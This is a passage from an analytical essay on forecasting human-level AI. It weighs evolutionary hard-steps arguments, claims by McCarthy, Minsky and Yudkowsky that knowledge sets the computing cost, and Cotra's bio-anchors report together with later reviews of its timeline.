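Moravec had used evidence of this kind in 1976. He compared intelligence with flight, noting that birds, bats and insects all flew before people did, and argued that several separate examples of intelligence should give engineers great confidence. This is a better argument than the one he gave Hanson in 1998, because it depends on successes outside our own ancestry.

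The evidence has some gaps. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended to human-level intelligence, just as nobody can turn a chess program into a general intelligence by improving its chess. The common ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once.

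The biologist Ernst Mayr thought human-level intelligence was very unlikely to evolve, since only one of about 50 billion species had developed it. But the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. People have already driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche that a second toolmaking species would need. Shulman's slides on the subject left open three possibilities, of which only the first favors Moravec's position: human intelligence evolves fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the wormlike ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend.

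### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life had appeared on Earth about halfway through the sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. He saw no reason for evolution to take about as long as a star burns, so he thought it typically needs either much less time or far more. If it needed much less, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it typically needs far more, so on most planets the star burns out before intelligent life evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

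*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends the assumption that unrelated processes rarely take similar lengths of time. Only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, or 1.3 per cent, have half-lives within a factor of ten of the Earth's year.

Carter attributed the long time to a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose such a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year. The chance that it has happened by year t is about λt. Among planets where it happens before the deadline T, the share where it has happened by year t is:

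λt ÷ λT = t ÷ T

The λ cancels out, so on the planets that succeed, a step that would normally take 100 billion years happens just as early as one that would normally take 100 trillion.

Hanson compared this with picking five locks by trial and error within an hour. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so most attempts fail. In his example of a successful attempt, the three longest times were about 15, 17 and 19 minutes, too similar to show which lock was the hardest. Hanson (1998) showed in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the time between the last step and the deadline should also be similar to the time each hard step took.

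If n hard steps have to happen in order within a habitable period of length T, the average time left after the last step is T ÷ (n + 1). Shulman and Bostrom assumed that Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain before the brightening sun makes it too hot. That fits four steps, which was also Watson's (2008) best guess. Carter originally proposed only one or two because he expected life to have about five billion years left.

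The remaining time also limits how many hard steps there can have been. With seven, the share of successful planets that would have finished as early as Earth is:

(4.4 ÷ 5.5)^7 = 0.21

With 100 steps, the share falls to about two in ten billion, so evolution probably didn't depend on hundreds of separate, extremely unlikely events. Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results* that the statistician David Aldous extended the timing result to many branching routes, so it doesn't require a single path to intelligence. If disasters such as asteroid impacts often wiped out the species that had passed a hard step, the planets that succeeded would be those that got through the later steps unusually fast, and the model would underestimate the number of steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include such setbacks.

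Encouragingly, the model implies that there was probably at most one hard step between an ape's brain and ours. If human intelligence was the last of five hard steps, the other four should be spread randomly over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those four happened in the last six million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is only about half a per cent. However, the one step that remains could have been almost impossibly hard.

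### How hard the steps were

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how hard the steps were, not how many there were. Drexler, a co-author, had once calculated what it would take to simulate evolution. The team assumed almost nothing about how long each step normally takes, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from about five minutes to 10^19 years, and then updated on the dates in the fossil record.

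With the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence as the steps, more than 99 per cent of the probability went to cases in which a planet like Earth had less than a 1 per cent chance of completing them in time. But because λ cancels out, we can't use fossils to tell a very hard step from an almost impossible one. The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of 10^19 years. If the limit were about 16 billion years, half the probability would go to cases in which the chance was better than 1 per cent.

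Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged this dependence but thought such a low limit was unreasonable. They pointed out that if a step had occurred a second time independently, it could not be extremely rare. Multicellular life, for example, is thought to have arisen more than 40 times.

### Whether the Earth delayed evolution

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason for a long delay in our arrival. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) replied that Earth scientists know of several. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals needed oxygen too, so they probably couldn't have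 evolved in the first half of that history. Intelligence may have taken a long time to evolve because the Earth couldn't support it earlier.

They also questioned whether the supposed hard steps really happened only once. Other species may have taken the same steps and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first species to succeed may have prevented others from following. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this step had happened twice.

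For intelligence, Mills and colleagues cited a comparative study that found no higher human mental ability that lacked some precursor in other animals. Other human species, such as Neanderthals, may have been about as intelligent as we are before ours displaced them. Neanderthals would be only a weak second example of such intelligence evolving, because they shared nearly all of our evolutionary history.

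In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) accepted that each step might have happened only once conditions were right, but thought this left a coincidence unexplained. The gaps between the major steps are similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left, as the hard-steps model predicts.

The similarity of the gaps is weaker evidence than it looks. Mills and colleagues found an average of 0.84 billion years between their five candidate steps, with the longest gap only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps should happen at random times, which usually produces less even gaps. If random events divide a period into four gaps, the longest averages about half of the period and the shortest a sixteenth. Researchers had also proposed even spacing as a criterion for choosing the steps, so the even spacing of the chosen steps is less surprising. The match with the time remaining is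 harder to dismiss, although it is limited evidence because it rests on a single number.

The rise of oxygen might also have been unlikely. Mills and colleagues thought oxygen would probably have risen eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but conceded that if they were wrong, a version of the hard-steps model would survive, with geological steps in place of biological ones. They presented their account as a testable alternative and didn't claim to have refuted Carter. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should be common on old enough Earth-like planets. Hanson objected that the universe looks empty, so something must be stopping life from spreading.

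It matters a great deal for AI which steps in evolution were hard. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, proposed two, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so evolution had to produce both together. Even if this conjecture is right, engineers don't face the same obstacles, because computers already have codes and interpreters for them, and a machine can learn language from the enormous amount that people have written. Engineers also don't need to repeat any luck involved in the origin of life or of oxygen-producing bacteria.

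### What is left of the optimistic argument

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The argument has strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. The evidence is best for the development from early nervous systems to brains like those of crows and octopuses. Since this happened along several separate lines, it probably didn't need extraordinary luck, unless the luck was already present in their common ancestor. The development from there to human intelligence has only one example, and there is no good way to measure how lucky it was.

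The objection doesn't affect estimates of how much computation the brain uses, which would be the same whether the brain evolved easily or through incredible luck. Engineers also don't need to repeat that luck if they can copy the result, and they have billions of working brains to study. Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods would still make sense even if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, provided researchers could understand what they were copying.

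Engineers can also escape some dead ends that evolution can't. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the first nervous systems on most planets might be of a kind that never leads to human intelligence but spreads so successfully that no better kind could replace it. Engineers could run into similar dead ends, but they can abandon a design and start again.

Moravec's conclusion that a feasible amount of trial and error would be enough is much harder to defend. Even if evolution needed no special luck, its experiments ran in parallel across the planet for hundreds of millions of years. For a research programme to succeed in a few decades, engineers' foresight would have to make an enormous number of those trials unnecessary, and the fossil record provides no evidence of how many it could eliminate.

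## The argument that knowledge, not biology, sets the cost

The better engineers understand what they are building, the more of evolution's trials they could skip. On the knowledge-first view, this understanding largely determines how much computation a mind would require. Engineers who knew enough could build one on existing computers, but they might need as much computation as evolution used if they knew nothing.

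### McCarthy and Minsky

In a set of questions and answers for general readers, revised in November 2007, McCarthy wrote that in his opinion the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for AI. He noted that some people thought AI needed much faster machines as well as new ideas. AI laboratories in the 1970s used machines of about 1 MIPS. If McCarthy meant those machines, he thought a mind could run on a hundred-millionth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain.

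He argued that programs have only the abilities their designers understand well enough to write down. In his view, if a program needs an enormous amount of computation to match a person, its designers "lack understanding of the intellectual mechanisms" that would do the job efficiently. He didn't calculate how much computation would be enough.

McCarthy's main examples were board games. A person divides a position into parts, analyses each one and then considers how they interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole and compensated with far more computation, many millions of times as much in Deep Blue's case. McCarthy expected programs to reach human level with much less computation once programmers understood the human method. He thought competitions were distracting them, and compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing.

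Chess software did become more efficient. In the comparison Christiano described, a later program could have won the 1995 championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computing. But a factor of 50 is far smaller than 100 million, and the later program's developers had mostly improved the search and the scoring of positions, without working out how people divide up the board.

McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers believed fundamental new ideas were needed, and that nobody could therefore predict when AI would reach human level. He compared the two main approaches, imitating people and formalising common sense, to racers who both seemed to be walking.

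Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had made a similar claim about hardware a decade earlier. In Chapter 8, "Smart Machines" (1996), he wrote that "our computers are powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", provided that people could describe the minds clearly enough for programmers. But he also credited faster computers and larger memories with the growth of AI in the 1960s, and he had co-founded Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine.

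Minsky thought researchers were missing a way to combine methods. In the 1960s he and Seymour Papert had tried to build a robot with eyes and hands. One researcher wrote a program that looked for the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden and others were decoration. Another tried to recognise surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only sometimes. Giving the robot several methods made it more robust, though it never became reliable. Minsky concluded that people have several ways of doing everything and so rarely get stuck, and he expected the brain to depend on hundreds or even thousands of principles.

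His own experience also gave him reason to doubt that bigger machines would be enough. As a student he built a learning machine from about 400 vacuum tubes, which simulated a rat finding its way through a maze. Larger networks sometimes did worse, and on some problems the machine seemed to learn nothing. He didn't expect artificial evolution to be enough either. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, he pointed out that evolutionary programs don't have the billions of years that natural selection had, and said he wanted more people working on theories.

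McCarthy and Minsky were well placed to judge how little AI researchers understood. Their judgment is good evidence that a lack of knowledge was holding the field back, but it doesn't show that the hardware was sufficient.

### Yudkowsky before 2008

Yudkowsky later made the most detailed case for the knowledge-first view, but at first he based his predictions of when AI would arrive partly on hardware. Yudkowsky (1998) told Hanson in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* that the history of AI was "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He acknowledged that some fields, such as voice recognition, had the right principles and were improving slowly because they lacked computing power.

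Five months later, someone on the Extropians list asked whether existing hardware could run an AI that improved itself. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, replied that a single supercomputer could run a seed AI in 2020 at the earliest, and that a Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary computers linked together, could do it in 2010. If someone found a way to make a large part of the internet work as one parallel computer, he wrote, "we could do it right now, if we had the software". That last answer is close to McCarthy's view, but the other two are hardware forecasts.

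Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to transcend human intelligence. He recalls wanting to ignore the hardware estimates and aim for 2005 anyway, and having a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005".

Eliezer Yudkowsky's next major paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, set out a theory of how the parts of a mind fit together. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he questioned whether hardware was the enabling factor at all. He suggested that builders with better hardware need less understanding, and that natural selection was the extreme case because it used vast computation and no understanding.

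### Computation as a function of knowledge

Yudkowsky developed this idea in his 2021 essay, mostly through invented conversations. In one, he debates Moravec in 1988, when he was actually eight years old. He labels his Moravec and his spokesman for Open Philanthropy as imaginary, and a third character, Humbali, is fictional. Their lines serve to present an argument and are not evidence of what Moravec or Cotra thought.

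Yudkowsky does present one exchange as real. He recalls asking Kurzweil, at a talk in about 2004, whether Moore's law could stay on the same track once AIs were doing the research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep it on track. Yudkowsky thought this answer treated the graph of Moore's law as more fundamental than the people whose work produced it.

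The essay's main argument is that the date of human-level AI depends on three things. One is how much computing power builders can get. Another is how much they know about intelligence and computer science. The last is how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. AI becomes possible when:

computing power available ≥ computing power needed, given what the builders know

Forecasters can plot the left side, but to plot the right side they would need to know how fast knowledge will grow and how much computation each advance will save. Yudkowsky thinks they know almost nothing about either.

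Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a project can afford 10^20 operations, the amount it can afford grows tenfold every five years, and the best known method needs 10^38. The project has to close a gap of 18 orders of magnitude:

| How fast new knowledge reduces the computation needed | Years until the project can afford it |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 90 |
| Tenfold every five years | 45 |
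| Tenfold every year | 15 |

The hardware trend is the same in every row. Someone who knew it perfectly could still be wrong by 75 years.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could predict when the minimum would reach a given level without knowing what it is now.

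He believes knowledge could eventually vastly reduce the computing needed. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. This idea is far more speculative than the claim that knowledge matters, but people tend to underestimate what old computers can do.

In an online argument about such claims, one participant tried to show that an Intel 286, a personal-computer chip from the 1980s, couldn't even process images fast enough to catch a ball. The calculation assumed that the program would apply a simple filter to every pixel, taking 180 clock cycles for each:

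76,800 pixels × 180 cycles ÷ 12.5 million cycles per second = 1.1 seconds per image

Three images would take over three seconds, by which time the ball would have landed. An engineer who had written vision software replied that a sensible program could begin by checking one pixel in 16 and, once it had found its target, examine only the surrounding area in later images. This trick had taken the engineer's own software from 8 images per second with the processor fully occupied to 30 with it 5 per cent occupied, cutting the work per image by a factor of 75. The first participant conceded. The example shows that a confident lower limit can depend on an inefficient method, but it concerns a narrow task, and nobody knows whether similar savings are possible for a whole mind.

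For readers who still want to use biology, Yudkowsky suggests a scale with evolution at one end and a single brain at the other. If AI researchers had been given an unlimited computer in 1960, he writes, the quick route to AGI that needed the least computation might have been a huge evolutionary contest between programs, using about 10^43 operations. By 2021 they had gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. He estimates that this lowered the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude. Thirty years of one brain's activity come to about 10^24 operations, so by his estimate researchers had covered about ten of the 19 orders of magnitude between the two ends.

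On this scale, the computation needed falls from evolution-scale to brain-scale as builders go from knowing almost nothing to knowing a great deal. Yudkowsky doesn't trust the scale to give dates, because nobody can predict when the next large reduction will come. He also doesn't treat the brain-scale figure as a lower limit, because he thinks a mind could need less computation than a brain.

### Slow neurons and fast chips

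He expects a mind to need less computing than a brain uses, partly because neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second. Under neuroscientists' "100-step rule", any quick act of perception can therefore involve no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once.

A fast chip can perform 1,000 parallel operations one after another, but 1,000 slow processors can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. If such a calculation has a million steps, a chip that performs 10^9 steps per second finishes it in a millisecond. Processors that perform 100 steps per second take nearly three hours, no matter how many there are. A brain that needs the answer sooner has to find it another way, perhaps by looking up a vast number of stored patterns. Counting the operations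 in that method would overestimate the computation the problem requires.

This is a sound argument that chips have an advantage, but the size of the advantage depends on how much of thinking can be done in long chains of steps. The advantage may be small for recognising a face and large for arithmetic. AI developers have also relied heavily on the brain's approach of performing huge numbers of simple operations side by side, which neural networks do on chips designed for that purpose.

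Yudkowsky also argues that biology is inefficient, especially at functions that evolved recently. ATP synthase, the molecular machine that produces a cell's main energy supply, may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the physical limit at its temperature. Human general intelligence is much newer than neurons, so he doubts that its methods are even 1 per cent as efficient as they could be.

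Jacob Cannell commented on Yudkowsky's essay that the brain was already about as efficient as practical hardware of its kind can be. Another commenter replied that Cannell was discussing energy, whereas the argument was about how many computations a mind needs. The reply is fair, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's case, since his figure of half a million is about energy too. A brain could waste energy on every operation and still use very few operations. The recent origin of human intelligence is better evidence that there is room for improvement, though it doesn't show how much.

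### Twenty watts

The brain uses about 20 watts of power. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AGI will also use computation differently, and that people take comparisons of their operation counts seriously only because they don't know the details.

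Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a reply three weeks after the essay. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the evidence for it were similar. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and start succeeding at vision and speech as it approached a brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions.

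Karnofsky's reply is persuasive. The comparison with power shows that matching a brain's use of some resource isn't enough to justify a forecast, but it doesn't show that every resource is equally uninformative. Computation is more directly involved in thinking than electricity is, and Moravec had at least some evidence in 1998 that vision programs improved with more of it. But much of the evidence Karnofsky had in mind came from neural networks after 2012, so someone reading Moravec in 2000 had far less reason to think computation was the right measure.

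### Whether hardware and knowledge are separate

The inequality above puts hardware on one side and knowledge on the other, but Shulman argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that hardware also affects knowledge. Researchers with more computing power have more reason to develop methods that need a lot of it, and they can run more experiments. Moravec's slow computer at Stanford, for example, had prevented him from testing ideas. A forecaster who tracks hardware is therefore tracking one of the causes of better software.

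Shulman also pointed out that new algorithms often don't work well on old hardware. If so, some of the progress that people credit to ideas was possible only because machines had improved. He cited experiments that ran old and new software on old and new machines and tended to show that hardware had contributed more.

Kosoy wasn't convinced, and asked whether any amount of computing would let a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that replied using simple rules, compete with the language model GPT-3. It clearly wouldn't, because ELIZA has no way to use the extra computation.

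Yudkowsky raised a related objection to Cotra's forecast, which assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. At that rate, 15 years of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 50. Researchers in 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 by using their own methods and 50 times as much computation as that system used. He thought this was plainly false, because many of the methods of 2006 didn't improve much with more computation.

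Both arguments can be right if, as Xu suggested, each method benefits from more computing power only within a certain range. Hardware would then be a useful guide to progress over decades but not in any particular year, because nobody knows how long the next discovery will take.

### The brain as an upper limit

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the biological figures. Cotra didn't need to predict how people would build AI. If a wasteful method would certainly work, and projects will be able to afford it by 2060, then AI should exist by that date, because someone will have used either that method or a cheaper one. New knowledge can only bring the date forward, so the upper limit holds even though the function is unknown.

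Yudkowsky had anticipated this. He argued that a method provides an upper limit only if it works, and he doubted that Cotra's would. He guessed that a brain-sized GPT model trained with 2021 methods would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT design might not be enough, but thought that something fairly similar, with decades of further innovation, probably would be.

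Yudkowsky also conceded to his imaginary opponent that it was hard to reconcile his claim that Cotra's forecast was too late with his claim that it provided no upper limit. He revised his position to say that he learned very little from the biological estimate, and that he separately expected AI to come sooner.

The reply works better for some biological figures than for others. Moravec's 10^14 operations per second can't be an upper limit on the hardware needed, since supercomputers passed it in 2005 without anyone building a human-level AI. The total computation used by evolution is a much safer limit, unless evolution was very lucky, but it is so large that it rules out little. Shulman still found it useful for rejecting extremely high estimates of the effort AI would need. He also thought a system with less computing than an insect's brain was less likely to become an AGI than one in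 the middle of the range. Both conclusions are modest, but neither would follow if Yudkowsky's argument were right.

### A rough figure or none

Forecasters have to put some probability on AI arriving by a given date, and in Yudkowsky's essay, Humbali argues that anyone who is unsure should move towards a rough biological estimate. Yudkowsky replies that a wide margin of error doesn't make an irrelevant number useful. He thinks the right answer to Moravec's question in 1999 was "I don't know". He adds that a long and careful report may even do harm, because its many alternative calculations make readers trust it more.

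He also shows that being uncertain doesn't favour any particular forecast. Someone might expect AGI to take about another 50,000 years because people have already existed for at least that long without building it. This forecast spreads its probability very widely, but it gives AGI only about a 1 per cent chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which sounds extremely confident. Whether a forecast counts as cautious depends on the question the forecaster has in mind.

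Karnofsky compared the biological forecasts with what he took to be the common view, that AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. By that standard, he thought Moravec had done impressively well. He understood Moravec's 1988 forecast to be 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky's own middle estimate was about 2060, and if AI came sooner than that, Moravec's forecast would look even better. Moravec's actual dates for cheap humanlike machines were later than Karnofsky thought, which strengthens Karnofsky's case.

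Yudkowsky also distrusted these forecasts because of a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict AI about 30 years ahead. Vinge's 1993 forecast of "within thirty years" fits the rule, as does Cotra's middle estimate in 2020, which was 2050. Karnofsky thought the data fitted the rule poorly and noted that he and others had drawn very different dates from Cotra's report. Moravec doesn't fit it well either, since he predicted humanlike machines in about 40 years in both 1988 and 1998. If AI does arrive within a few decades of those forecasts, it will not have been a mistake to predict that it would.

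### How each side counts deep learning

From about 2012, AI advanced rapidly through deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Shulman counted this in favour of Moravec's approach. He wrote that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, but that the boom depended heavily on computing power and came when roughly the right amount was available. He also thought the essay had been unfair to Moravec, who had expected researchers to need much more computing than one brain uses in a lifetime.

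Yudkowsky counted deep learning as an advance in knowledge. His evidence was a competition that Netflix launched in 2006, which offered $1 million for better predictions of how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 combined 107 models from about half a dozen families. The team had spare computing power, but nobody then had a standard way to get better results by using more of it. Larger networks helped little, and networks with more layers didn't work. A forecaster who knew the brain's exact computing power in 2006 still couldn't have predicted that researchers were about to solve this problem.

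Deep learning is harder to reconcile with McCarthy and Minsky's expectation that people would have to understand the mechanisms of thought before they could program them. Developers instead learned how to train networks whose workings they didn't understand. McCarthy could have replied that the huge amount of computation shows how little developers understood. But if success with little computation would also have counted as evidence for the value of knowledge, no result could count against the view.

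More specific predictions are a better test. Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT approach would stall at about the level of GPT-4 looks wrong, since language models have far surpassed GPT-4, although developers also added new training methods. Karnofsky's expectation that something similar to GPT would be a strong contender has held up better. Yudkowsky's example of how knowledge might reduce the computation needed was the mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input. He didn't expect it to go anywhere, but many leading models now use it, which supports his general claim that researchers would keep finding methods that need less computation.

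He was also surprised by how well such systems worked. When he argued with Hanson about how far AI designs could improve without special programming for each field, he had intended his claims as lower limits. His reaction to the Go program AlphaGo and to GPT-3 made him suspect that he had forgotten they were only lower limits.

Yudkowsky defends Moravec against the charge of overlooking the computation needed for training. He writes that in 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and then ran it, and few people imagined using millions of times as much computation to train a system as to run it. Yudkowsky himself expected in 1999 that an AI would learn while it was thinking. His defence is fair to Moravec's position in 1988, but by 1998 Moravec was treating training as a separate job that needed far more powerful computers.

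## What it costs to train a mind

By the early 2000s, people had estimated what a brain does in a second and what evolution did in half a billion years. Few of them worked out the quantity in between, which is the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations per second:

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

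This lifetime figure is as uncertain as the brain estimates behind it. Moravec's 10^14 operations per second gives a total of 10^23 operations, and Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 gives 10^26. Cotra's 10^41 for evolution is still 10^15 times larger than the higher of these totals. Going from 10^24 to 10^41 would take about 56 doublings, or 56 to 113 years at the doubling times of one to two years that people then assumed.

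The lifetime figure also helps explain why little happened when computers became as fast as a brain. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, but it would have needed about 120 years to perform 10^24 operations. Even a single training run of 10^23 operations would have taken 12 years. By 2020, Fugaku could perform 10^24 operations in a month.

### What forecasters said about learning

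In 1998, Bostrom had an estimate of the brain's speed and a plan for a machine that would learn as a child does. But he estimated dates by comparing computers only with the brain's speed. A machine as fast as a brain would presumably take as long as a child to grow up, so hardware ready in 2004 would not have produced an adult-level mind until the 2020s or 2030s. Completing 30 years of learning in three months would need a machine 120 times faster.

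Bostrom doubted that backpropagation could train a mind, because training time tended to rise dramatically with the number of neurons. The method also required feedback on the size and direction of every output neuron's error, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few well-defined tasks. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, was more realistic because it doesn't need this feedback. But nobody had explained how it could produce everything a brain learns, and he expected that it would at least have to be combined with learning from rewards.

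Language models don't need a teacher to supply the right answers, because the network learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the text already contains that word. Bostrom was right that the computation needed for training rises steeply as networks grow, but developers paid for it. If a network with ten times as many connections also needs ten times as much data, training it takes 100 times as much computation.

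Moravec accounted for training better than most, because his factory computers were 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own. If the robot had a brain-scale computer, the factory machine would do 10^17 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. Moravec didn't calculate this total, but it is close to the number of operations Google used in 2022 to train PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time. PaLM couldn't do a person's job, so the match is better evidence of Moravec's sense of scale than of how much computation it takes to train a mind.

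### Cotra's report

In 2020 Cotra combined brain-scale and evolution-scale computation in a single forecast. She asked when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned in her online announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), that the numbers were "very much in flux".

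She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation AI uses, gives these figures in its summary of the report:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
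| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

Thirty-two years at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s comes to only 10^24 FLOP, but the lifetime anchor is far higher. According to Epoch AI's summary, it started at about 10^27 FLOP, and Cotra raised it to 10^28 because 10^27 seemed too low. One reason was that machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another was that 10^27 made it quite likely that a project on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, would already have produced transformative AI. The step from 10^24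 to 10^27 probably reflects a similar allowance for inefficiency.

Most of the weight went to the three network anchors, which combine the brain's speed with experience from machine learning. They assume that the model does about as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would process in one second. For a language model, that is about three or four words. The brain's speed then sets the size of the network, and the size determines how many examples it needs:

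training computation = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

The last factor, horizon length, is how much experience the model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that learns to run a company. Each range of horizons in the table is a thousand times longer than the one before, and the medians rise by a factor of about 300. Cotra considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

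Under the genome anchor, training is a search for something like a genome. This search is more efficient than evolution's because it uses gradient descent instead of random changes. The anchor's compute estimate is still high because Cotra assumed that feedback on a genome takes years to arrive.

To convert her estimates of the computation needed into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She estimated an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

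In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called this the best available method, though he acknowledged that it had much less of a track record than climate modelling. It was an advance on the debate of 2000. Someone who held the brain-scale or evolution-scale view could put more weight on the matching anchor and see how far the date moved.

### Why the date was probably too late

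In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought she had been right about the main things, since AI had improved mostly because developers used more computation, and she had come close on the growth of spending and the price of computing. But by then most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible.

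He blamed algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make each operation about 30 per cent more useful every year, but later data from Epoch AI suggested that its usefulness tripled every year. Over ten years, the same computation would become about 14 times as useful at Cotra's rate and about 59,000 times as useful at Epoch's.

Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that narrow test, and she expected progress on a general system to be harder. Alexander cites later research showing that measured progress can vary tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard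 tasks, which leave more room for improvement. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in her estimate, and the choice of test accounts for the rest.

She also assumed that, for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, better algorithms could reduce the computation needed by a factor of at most about 100 by the end of the century. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would reach that limit in just over four years.

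A short calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply that useful computation grows about 2.5 times a year:

| Growth in useful computation per year | Source of the rate | Years to cross twelve orders | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
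| 2.5 times | Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Tom Davidson | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | Epoch AI's data | 12 | 2032 |

These dates are close to what the full models produced. Davidson's 2023 version, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

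Nobody yet knows when human-level AI will arrive, so Alexander was comparing Cotra's date with other forecasts. The growth rates are measurements, which makes them firmer evidence of an error than the date. It is also hard to say that one parameter explains everything. A reply on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra had shortened her own forecast in 2022 for about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress.

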